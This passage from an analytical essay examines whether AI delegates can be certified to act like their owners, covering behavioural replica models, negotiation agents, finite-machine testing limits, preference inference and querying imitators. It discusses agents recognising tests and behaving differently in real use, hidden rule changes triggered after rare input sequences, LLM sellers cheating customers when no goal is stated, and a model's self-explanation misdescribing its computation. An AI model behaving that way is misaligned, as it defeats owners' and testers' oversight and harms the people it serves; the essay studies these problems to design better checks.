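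Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and most criticism has been of this claim. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". According to Pirolli, an early version of the paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published version makes a more moderate claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing behaviour is evidence of similar mechanisms, and argues that anyone interpreting a fine-tuned model's performance must examine its training data closely. A model that has seen thousands of people play a game may have learned the patterns of that game rather than how people think.

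The original paper partly answers the objection about training data, because Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments it had not been trained on. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar game's story with magic carpets, and another gave players three options where a similar game had two. In the carpet game, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 60 percent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 53 percent for Llama. In a study of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, the figures were 19 and 15 percent. So Centaur learned something that carries over to new tasks, though this could still be a set of general behavioural patterns.

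Altering or removing a task's instructions is a more direct way to find out what such a model relies on. Suppose the instructions for the game with two options tell players to earn as little as possible. People who understood them would choose the worse option. A model that still predicted the better option would evidently be following patterns from other games instead of the instructions. The results of removing the instructions are harder to interpret. If the predictions stay good, the model is probably relying on the player's earlier choices, but a human observer who didn't know the rules could also learn to predict a player from those choices. Someone who wants a behavioural replica might not mind this reliance on earlier choices, as long as the rules never change.

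There is also little evidence that training on many people's choices makes a model better at imitating one person. When Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur instead of GPT, the twins did worse. The researchers suggest that the weaker base model or their own prompt formatting may be the reason. Ahn and colleagues examined two other models that researchers had fine-tuned on survey participants' answers. Both captured less of people's particular responses than they had before fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model's answers varied almost as much as people's, which made them look more human as a group, but the model was worse at predicting who would give which answer.

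Park and colleagues got a better result by fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. It matched 75.2 percent of new participants' survey answers, up from 69.0 percent before training. When the training used only demographic facts instead of the full records, it matched 62.2 percent, so the gain depended on information about the individual beyond demographics.

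The results probably differ because Park and colleagues tested their model on people left out of its training, but with questions that were included in it. Ahn and colleagues tested this explanation with a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science studies. One version of the model explained 7.6 percent of the individual variation in those studies and 0.7 percent in 40 new ones. A model without the extra training explained 1.8 percent in the new studies. Training on a thousand traders' decisions might therefore produce good copies of other traders in the same market, but those copies might not reproduce the traders' responses to a cost shock that was absent from the training.

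In the economic games, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model had an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample mean for everyone. It achieved this by giving nearly everybody the same answer, which can work because predicting the median choice gives a smaller average error than predicting the mean.

### Delegates that follow written instructions

A delegate's owner writes what they want and the model decides everything else, so the delegate doesn't need a record of the owner's past. Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra studied this arrangement in 2025 by letting people instruct language models to negotiate for them. According to Erlei and Meub's summary in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), people's personality traits affected how their agents behaved, the agents often agreed on an even split as people do, and outcomes varied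 more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also cites the study as evidence that substantial differences between owners persist under delegation.

The instructions evidently carried something about the owner into the negotiation. But a difference between two delegates can match a difference between their owners even if neither delegate acts as its owner would. A cautious person's delegate may be more cautious than a bold person's, while both are much bolder than the people they represent. To rule this out, researchers would need to have the same people negotiate for themselves under the same conditions. The increased variation in outcomes is a reason to doubt that the delegates copied their owners faithfully, since faithful copies should have left it roughly unchanged.

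Written instructions also leave gaps. Many of the strategies that people described in Mash and colleagues' games were too vague to code, but a language model will still follow a vague instruction. If it has to decide what counts as "close" to 21 in blackjack, the choice may reflect the model's defaults more than what the owner would choose. If two buyers both write "pay a fair price and don't rush", they get the same delegate even if one would wait ten minutes longer than the other. If one of them switches to another company's model, her delegate may bargain differently with the same instructions. Similarly, Gemini's agents conceded more readily than GPT-5.4's in Struski and colleagues' market.

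Erlei and Meub's own experiment illustrates how much an agent's behavior can depend on what its owner leaves out of the instructions. They simulated markets in which sellers know more than customers about what the customers need, as mechanics and doctors often do. GPT-5.1 agents played both sides. Without a stated goal, the sellers tried to cheat customers when they could, by providing too little or charging too much. When the instructions told them to care about inequality or the total benefit to everyone, the cheating almost disappeared. The researchers wrote these instructions, so the experiment doesn't test agents standing in for particular people. Still, if an honest mechanic had such an agent deal with customers and didn't think to mention honesty, the agent might cheat them in ways the mechanic never would.

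Most recent work on delegates tests whether they serve their owners well rather than whether they imitate them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares language models' bargaining with a theoretical equilibrium, on the grounds that a company needs an agent that advances its interests, whether or not it bargains like a human. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) notes that studies of shopping agents have largely tested whether the agents keep to explicit limits such as a budget. These studies count any action the instructions allow as a match, so an agent can pass even if its owner would have bought something else.

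*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) applies a similar standard to negotiations. Its 1,764 pairs of scenarios set one limit on what the agent may accept alone and another on what it may accept after asking its owner. In 30 percent of situations, the owner tightens these limits partway through. The benchmark's criteria for a good agent come from US law, which requires agents to be loyal, keep their principal's secrets and stay within their authority. The owner is simulated, so the benchmark can't test whether the agent's choices match a real person's.

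An agent can sometimes serve a person better by choosing differently from them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied systems that assign people to schools or jobs according to how each side ranks the other. Some of these systems are designed so that participants gain nothing by misstating their preferences, yet people often misstate them. Language-model delegates reported preferences truthfully much more often than human participants had in comparable experiments. If a person would have ranked a school lower than she really likes it, a truthful delegate may get her a better place, but it would score lower on a test that counts matching choices. The study compared groups, so it could not measure how often individuals would have agreed with their own delegates.

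For the same reason, a low agreement rate is ambiguous. A delegate may disagree with its owner because it misunderstood the instructions, filled a gap in them in its own way, or avoided a mistake the owner would have made. The owner could often tell these apart by reviewing the disagreements, but she would need to record her own choices first. Otherwise, she might decide that she would have done whatever turned out well.

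### The missing comparison in a double auction

None of these studies uses a double auction to compare a language-model trader with the person it represents. The market experiments compared groups of models with groups of people, and the studies that matched agents to individuals used surveys, simple games and imaginary purchases. So the comparison that Daniel and colleagues suggested in 2005 is still missing for the agents people are now most likely to use.

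The design with 400 paused markets could fill this gap with a few changes. Each trader would write instructions for a delegate instead of writing a program. The researchers would use one version of the language model throughout, because the same record can produce different answers in a newer model. They would also add two rivals for each delegate, the same model with no personal instructions and the same model with another trader's instructions. If the model without instructions matched a trader's choices as often as her delegate did, the agreement would come from the model's ordinary way of trading. If the model with another trader's instructions matched her choices as often, her instructions would have added nothing specific to her.

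On current evidence, a delegate would probably agree with its owner fairly often, mainly because most traders wait most of the time, but much less often on decisions where traders differ. Records of actual trading look like a better source than interviews, since Ahn and colleagues learned far more from people's earlier answers to the same questions than from their general profiles. The researchers could test this by making a second agent for each trader, with logs of five trading sessions in its prompt instead of the written instructions. Markets never repeat exactly, so this agent would still have to infer from the old trades what the trader would do at prices she had not yet seen.

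## Whether matching actions can certify a procedure without looking inside

If an agent passes the test with 400 paused markets, its owner will want to use it in markets where nobody has tested it. Daniel and colleagues similarly hoped that bank executives who would never come to a laboratory might still supply an avatar, which researchers could run repeatedly. The executive wouldn't be there to object to a trade, so the researchers would have to rely entirely on the earlier validation.

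A certificate of this kind rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The agent matched the person in the cases tested.
2. Those cases represent the cases that matter.
3. The agent acts the same whether or not someone is testing it.
4. Anything that matches the person across all the cases that matter follows the same procedure.

If all four are true, the agent follows the person's procedure. Someone who only wants a behavioural replica can do without the last one.

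People often reverse their own choices, so one could object that a person has no fixed behaviour for an agent to match. The 400-market design addresses this by comparing probabilities instead of single choices. The agent then matches the person's tendencies during the weeks of the test. That is enough for a certificate, but the certificate needs an expiry date because traders change their strategies.

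### Machines known only by their inputs and outputs

It is harder to establish that the tested cases represent the ones that matter. Edward Moore studied a mathematical version of this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to the next, and the experimenter sees the outputs but can't open the machine. Moore proved two things that matter here:

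- For any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there is another machine that gives the same outputs in all of those experiments and different outputs in some further one.
- If two machines have n states each, and some sequence of inputs makes their outputs differ, then a sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs does so.

If the machines have n and m states, the limit on sequence length is n + m − 1. We can sort the states of both machines into groups that respond alike to every single input, then to every sequence of two inputs, and so on. Each increase in length either splits a group or changes nothing, and once it changes nothing, longer sequences won't either. The n + m states start in one group, so at most n + m − 1 increases can split a group.

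For example, a program might see one ask at a time, accept it if it is 210 or lower, and otherwise wait. If each ask is classed only as low or high, this program needs just one state, because its choice doesn't depend on earlier asks. A second program does the same until its 500th trade, then accepts every ask. It needs 501 states, one for each number of trades from 0 to 499 and one for 500 or more. The limit is therefore 1 + 501 − 1 = 501 inputs, and the tester needs all 501 to tell these programs apart, because they differ only on a high ask that comes after at least 500 low ones.

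A tester who knows that the program has at most 501 states can therefore settle the matter with a finite test. Without a known limit, no test is long enough, because the program might change its rule one trade after the test ends.

Even with the limit, the test may be impossible to carry out. A tester can easily catch the program that counts its trades by letting it trade for long enough. But a program with 501 states might change its rule only after one particular sequence of 500 low and high asks. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ such sequences, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, and a tester who doesn't know the right one has practically no chance of finding it. Nine bits of memory are enough for 501 states, and a program with one kilobyte can have 2⁸¹⁹² states.

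The best reply is to control what the agent can remember. If the operator clears the agent's memory before every decision and shows it only the last three prices, the current ask and the buyer's limit, the agent can't count to 500. The tester can then treat decisions as independent draws, so a long random sample without a mismatch puts a low upper limit on the rate of disagreement.

Clearing the agent's memory works only if the operator controls everything that reaches the agent. The agent could still count its past trades if an account statement listed them. The agents on Daniel and colleagues' platform could also exchange private messages and react to news, and any message could in principle trigger a different rule. An agent that forgets everything also can't copy a trader who learns during the day.

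Moore's result is also limited when one of the two "machines" is a person, because a tester can restart a program as often as necessary but can't erase the person's memory of earlier questions. People choose partly at random, unlike Moore's machines, and nobody knows how many states a trader has. So Moore's result could help show that an agent follows a written rule, but not that the rule is the person's.

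### An agent that recognises the test

Current language models show signs of recognising tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. If an agent can tell a paused market in an experiment from a real one, it may follow its owner's rule in the experiment and some other rule in the real market. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, because they would all show only how the agent behaves in tests.

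This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive. It may have learned in training to answer carefully when questions are laid out like an exam, and so appear more patient in the test than it is when it trades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the previous model, includes a general warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

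A simple hand-written avatar does not raise this problem. One that only compares an ask with an average of past prices will respond to the same prices in the same way in an experiment and in a market, because it has no other information with which to tell the two apart.

The tester is protected because the avatar is a simple program, not because a person wrote it. People can also write software that behaves differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. The tester also has to know that the avatar is simple. This was easy in Lyon and Turin, where everyone could read the code, but someone who receives a finished program from a stranger has no such assurance.

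If an agent might recognise tests, the best remedy is to remove the difference between testing and use. The owner lets the agent trade in the real market and afterwards picks some of its decisions at random. In each case, she says what she would have done before she sees what the agent did. The agent can't behave better on the decisions that will be checked, because they are picked only after it has acted.

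Suppose a random draw picks 5 percent of decisions to check, and the agent follows a different rule from its owner's on 1 percent of them. After 1,000 decisions it has departed from her rule about ten times, and there is a 60 percent chance that the checks have missed every departure. After 10,000 decisions that chance is only about 0.6 percent. Random checks are therefore good at finding repeated departures, but they miss a single one 95 percent of the time, even if it is on the largest trade of the year. The owner could also check every large trade, but by then the money may be gone. An agent that can tell when the checks have ended could also change its behaviour at that point.

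### Goals and errors of reasoning

Even an agent that made the same choice as its owner in every situation might not share her procedure. If a procedure is a series of steps, Block's machine is a counterexample, because it only looks up its replies. A defender of the argument could instead define a person's procedure more loosely, as what she wants together with how well or badly she pursues it. Two traders with the same goals and the same weaknesses would then count as deciding in the same way, even if they did the arithmetic differently.

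Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that choices don't determine even this much. They describe a person by two things. The reward function R gives a number for how much she wants to take each action in each situation. The planner p turns the reward function into a strategy, and contains all her biases and mistakes. With S for her strategy,

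p(R) = S

They assume the observer already knows S completely, so watching her longer would add nothing. Many pairs of p and R still fit. The table shows four that fit Seller 1, who sold a unit with a private value of 100 for 175.

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To earn money | Fairly well, with some human errors |
| To lose money | So badly that she nearly always does the opposite of what she wants |
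| Nothing | By following a fixed list of actions |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | By taking whichever action she wants most at that moment |

Different pairs of a planner and a goal can produce the same choices at every decision point. Any goal is compatible with any strategy, because there is always a planner that outputs that strategy whatever the goal is.

Most people would rule out the last three rows as absurd, and might explain this by saying that the first is the simplest account of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that idea by measuring a pair's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair must contain enough information to produce her strategy, so its description cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the strategy. The pair in which the seller wants nothing and follows a list comes very close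 to this minimum, because its description is the strategy plus a few symbols.

The seller who wants to lose money is hardly more complicated to describe than the one who wants to earn it. The two descriptions differ by only two minus signs, one that reverses the goal and one that makes the planner reverse it back, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants profit or loss. Armstrong and Mindermann found that measures that also count a program's running time do no better.

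They also conjecture that a description of her that we would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number influences what she will pay, and why the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. If so, a preference for simplicity would lead to the wrong answer. The whole analysis also depends on the programming language used to measure a description's length. They acknowledge that their result fails in some contrived languages, and that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. But a language in which two minus signs added greatly to the length would be very strange, so the finding that a goal can't be distinguished from its opposite seems secure.

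This matters only if the owner wants something better than a copy of her own behavior. The sellers in the table make the same trades, even in markets with new fees or sudden shocks, because S covers those too. But if she tells the agent to keep her goals and drop her mistakes, an agent that thinks she wants profit will hold out for more than 175, while one that thinks she wants to lose money will give the unit away. An agent with no assumptions about her has no safe choice either. Whatever it does, there is some goal it can't rule out under which its result falls short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst failure would.

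Armstrong and Mindermann still thought the task might be possible, because people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few such assumptions would allow an observer to infer the rest from enough data. They cite existing studies of this kind by Owain Evans and colleagues, which infer a person's preferences together with specific weaknesses, such as planning only a short way ahead.

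In trading, modest assumptions seem to help a lot in telling preferences from mistakes. Suppose Seller 1 prefers more money to less, other things being equal, and acts on information she believes. She could have accepted 175 because she disliked waiting or because she underestimated her chance of a better price. To find out which, a tester could guarantee her a bid of 210 in ten minutes. If she still sells at 175, she is probably accepting less money to avoid the wait, and an agent that "corrected" this choice would be acting against her wishes. If she now waits, the earlier sale was more likely an error.

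The reply is less convincing for the agent than for the trader. We share these assumptions about people because we are people and have lived with others, but they may not hold for an agent trained to reproduce her choices. Such an agent may accept 175 because it wants money, because it learned to predict what she would do, or for no reason that "want" describes well. The tester would need separate grounds for any assumption about the agent's goals, and the obvious place to look for them is in how it was built.

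### Choosing the class of programs in advance

A tester can establish much more if they can restrict what kind of program the agent is before testing it. Suppose a trading platform lets users set only how many past trades to average, from 1 to 10, and how far above that average to pay, from 0 to 50, both in whole numbers. There are then 510 possible programs.

The tester can invent a price history in which the ten possible averages are more than 50 apart. Each program then has a different highest ask it will accept. The tester offers an ask in the middle of this range, and the answer rules out half of the programs. Nine questions are enough to find the right one, because 2⁹ is 512. In this class, matching choices identify the procedure, since no two programs follow the same strategy.

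Without the restriction, the same nine answers would be very little evidence of the agent's procedure, because a neural network or a stored table could also give them. The tester can ignore these possibilities only because the platform is known to exclude them. This is knowledge about the inside of the agent, even if nobody reads this particular agent's settings.

If the tester put the nine questions to the owner, her answers would also pick out one of the programs, however she actually decides. To find out whether she decides in anything like the way that program does, the tester would have to check whether it predicts her answers to further questions. Many people would probably fail this check, since a rule with two numbers is a crude description of a trader. Narrowing the class of programs makes an agent easier to certify, but it also makes the class less likely to include the owner's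 procedure.

The builder should hand over the finished agent before the tester draws the situations at random, so that nobody can adapt the agent to them. This rules out stored answers to a known test, whatever class of program the agent belongs to. It doesn't help detect behavior that depends on a rare trigger, because a random draw is unlikely to include the trigger.

### Imitators that ask when they are unsure

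Instead of certifying in advance that an agent will always match a person, one can build an agent that returns the decision to the person in doubtful cases. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such an imitator and proved how closely it follows the person. It works like this:

1. Start with a list of possible models of the person, and give each a weight for how likely it seems.
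2. Whenever the person makes a decision, raise the weights of the models that gave that decision a high probability and lower the others.
3. Take seriously only the top models. A model belongs to them if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number.
4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it. Take the action with that probability. With whatever probability is left over, ask the person to decide.

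Suppose the top models are the buyer who averages past prices and the agent that watches the gap between bid and ask, each with a 2 percent chance of acting against its rule. In a settled market, both rules lead to accepting a normal asking price. The lowest probability either model assigns is then 98 percent for accepting and 2 percent for waiting. These add up to 100 percent, so the imitator never asks the person what to do.

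After a jump in costs, the averaging model gives accepting a 2 percent chance and the gap model gives it 98 percent. The lower of the two probabilities is 2 percent for either action, so the imitator asks the buyer 96 percent of the time. Its past data didn't show which rule she follows, but this no longer leads to a bad purchase.

A possible change of rule after the 500th trade works the same way. If one of the top models includes that change, the imitator will start sending queries about high asks once the buyer has made 500 trades. The imitator can't consider every conceivable change, or it would be sending queries all the time, and the choice of α determines how many it considers.

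The guarantee depends on whether the top models always include the true model of the person. If w is the weight that the true model had at the start, the probability of this is at least

1 − α ÷ w

As long as the true model of the person is among the models the imitator uses, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would, because it uses the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. If the person would never bid above her private value, neither will the imitator. Counting the times it asks the person, its total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the person's, where θ is its chance of asking. If θ is at most 1 percent at each of 100 decisions, a disastrous series of trades is at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be with the person in charge (1.01¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7).

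This would be no achievement if the imitator asked at every step. Cohen and colleagues therefore also proved a limit on how often it asks. Over an unlimited run, the expected sum of θ³ is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24 ÷ w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so questions must become rarer, although they may never stop completely. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the imitator's choices converge to the person's, and that any event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator.

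Earlier guarantees, such as those of Ross and colleagues, apply to tasks that restart repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee does not require restarts, so it suits an investor who has only one set of savings.

They illustrated the method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star, based on the client's tastes. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't fit. The imitator started with about half a million models of her. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it queried her an average of 487 times per simulation, and no client left. Clients made requests in three out of eight steps, so she still handled about 4 percent of requests.

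The proven limit is much weaker than this result. If the half-million models start with equal weights, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example. An imitator could ask at every step for longer than the age of the universe and stay within it. Cohen and colleagues called the dependence on α unfortunate and didn't know whether a better limit was possible. The theorem shows that the questions eventually become rare, but a trader has to try out her agent to learn how often it will interrupt her.

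The method also requires the person to match one of the models on the list exactly, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. It also requires α to be well below the unknown weight w, and they had no general advice on how to choose it. When the list leaves the person out, the method can fail without warning, because disagreement between the models isn't a reliable sign of uncertainty if they all omit the same factor. For example, if the buyer hears that two trades at 258 were shams but none of the models takes rumours into account, they may all agree on accepting an ask of 240, and the imitator will then buy without asking her.

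The results about whole sequences of events also require the environment to respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. An anonymous market comes close to this, but only if asking the buyer takes no time. If the buyer needs a minute to answer, somebody else may buy the unit first.

Practical systems use rougher versions of the same idea. Cohen and colleagues mention an imitator by Menda and colleagues (2019) that defers to the person when several trained copies disagree too much, which made it more robust. Another, by Hoque and colleagues (2021), groups its questions so that the person answers more of them but is interrupted less often, which a trader would probably prefer.

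An imitator of this kind could reproduce the travel agent's choices very well, but it doesn't reproduce the procedure behind them. The travel agent relied on intuition, while the imitator compared hundreds of thousands of models. The guarantee also depends on knowing the imitator's algorithm. Someone given the imitator as a black box would see that it sometimes asks questions, but couldn't tell whether it would ask the next time it should.

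### What access to the inside would add

Reading a program can quickly answer questions that testing cannot. An instruction to change the rule after the 500th trade might take one line of code, as might an instruction to change it after a particular sequence of asks. The reader can see which information the program uses, and therefore whether it could recognise a test. The reader can also see whether it calculates an average or keeps a running total, a difference that never affects its choices.

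Access to the code may even help to separate goals from errors. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, a very strong hand. Bob could beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want Bob to win so that he will like her, and expect to lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action in this hand.

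Suppose Alice is a program with two possible versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below one half. Anyone who reads the two versions can see which one is written to win money.

Reading an agent's code reveals its procedure only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might contain something else. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the problem is worse for a real Alice, since somebody would have to identify the symbols in her brain and work out what they stand for. To show that an agent follows the same steps as its owner, a tester also has to know the owner's steps. The agent's code doesn't reveal those, so the tester still depends on her response times, her errors and what she says while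 she decides.

Long programs can also be too complicated to understand, and no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always act alike. Neural networks, such as the one behind one of the avatars, are even harder to understand because their code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. The rule a network follows is encoded in the values of those numbers, which nobody has labelled.

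Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to supply the labels by looking for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then changing a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. A tester who relied on correct answers and the model's own explanation would have certified the wrong procedure.

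The same work also fell far short of providing a certificate. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even those explanations covered a small part of what the network was doing. Tools and models have changed since then, but certifying a procedure is inherently difficult for this approach. Finding the part of a network that estimates a sum shows that the part exists. An owner about to hand over her savings needs to know that nothing in the network will change its rule after the 500th trade, and to show that, a researcher would have to account for everything in the network that could affect a trade.
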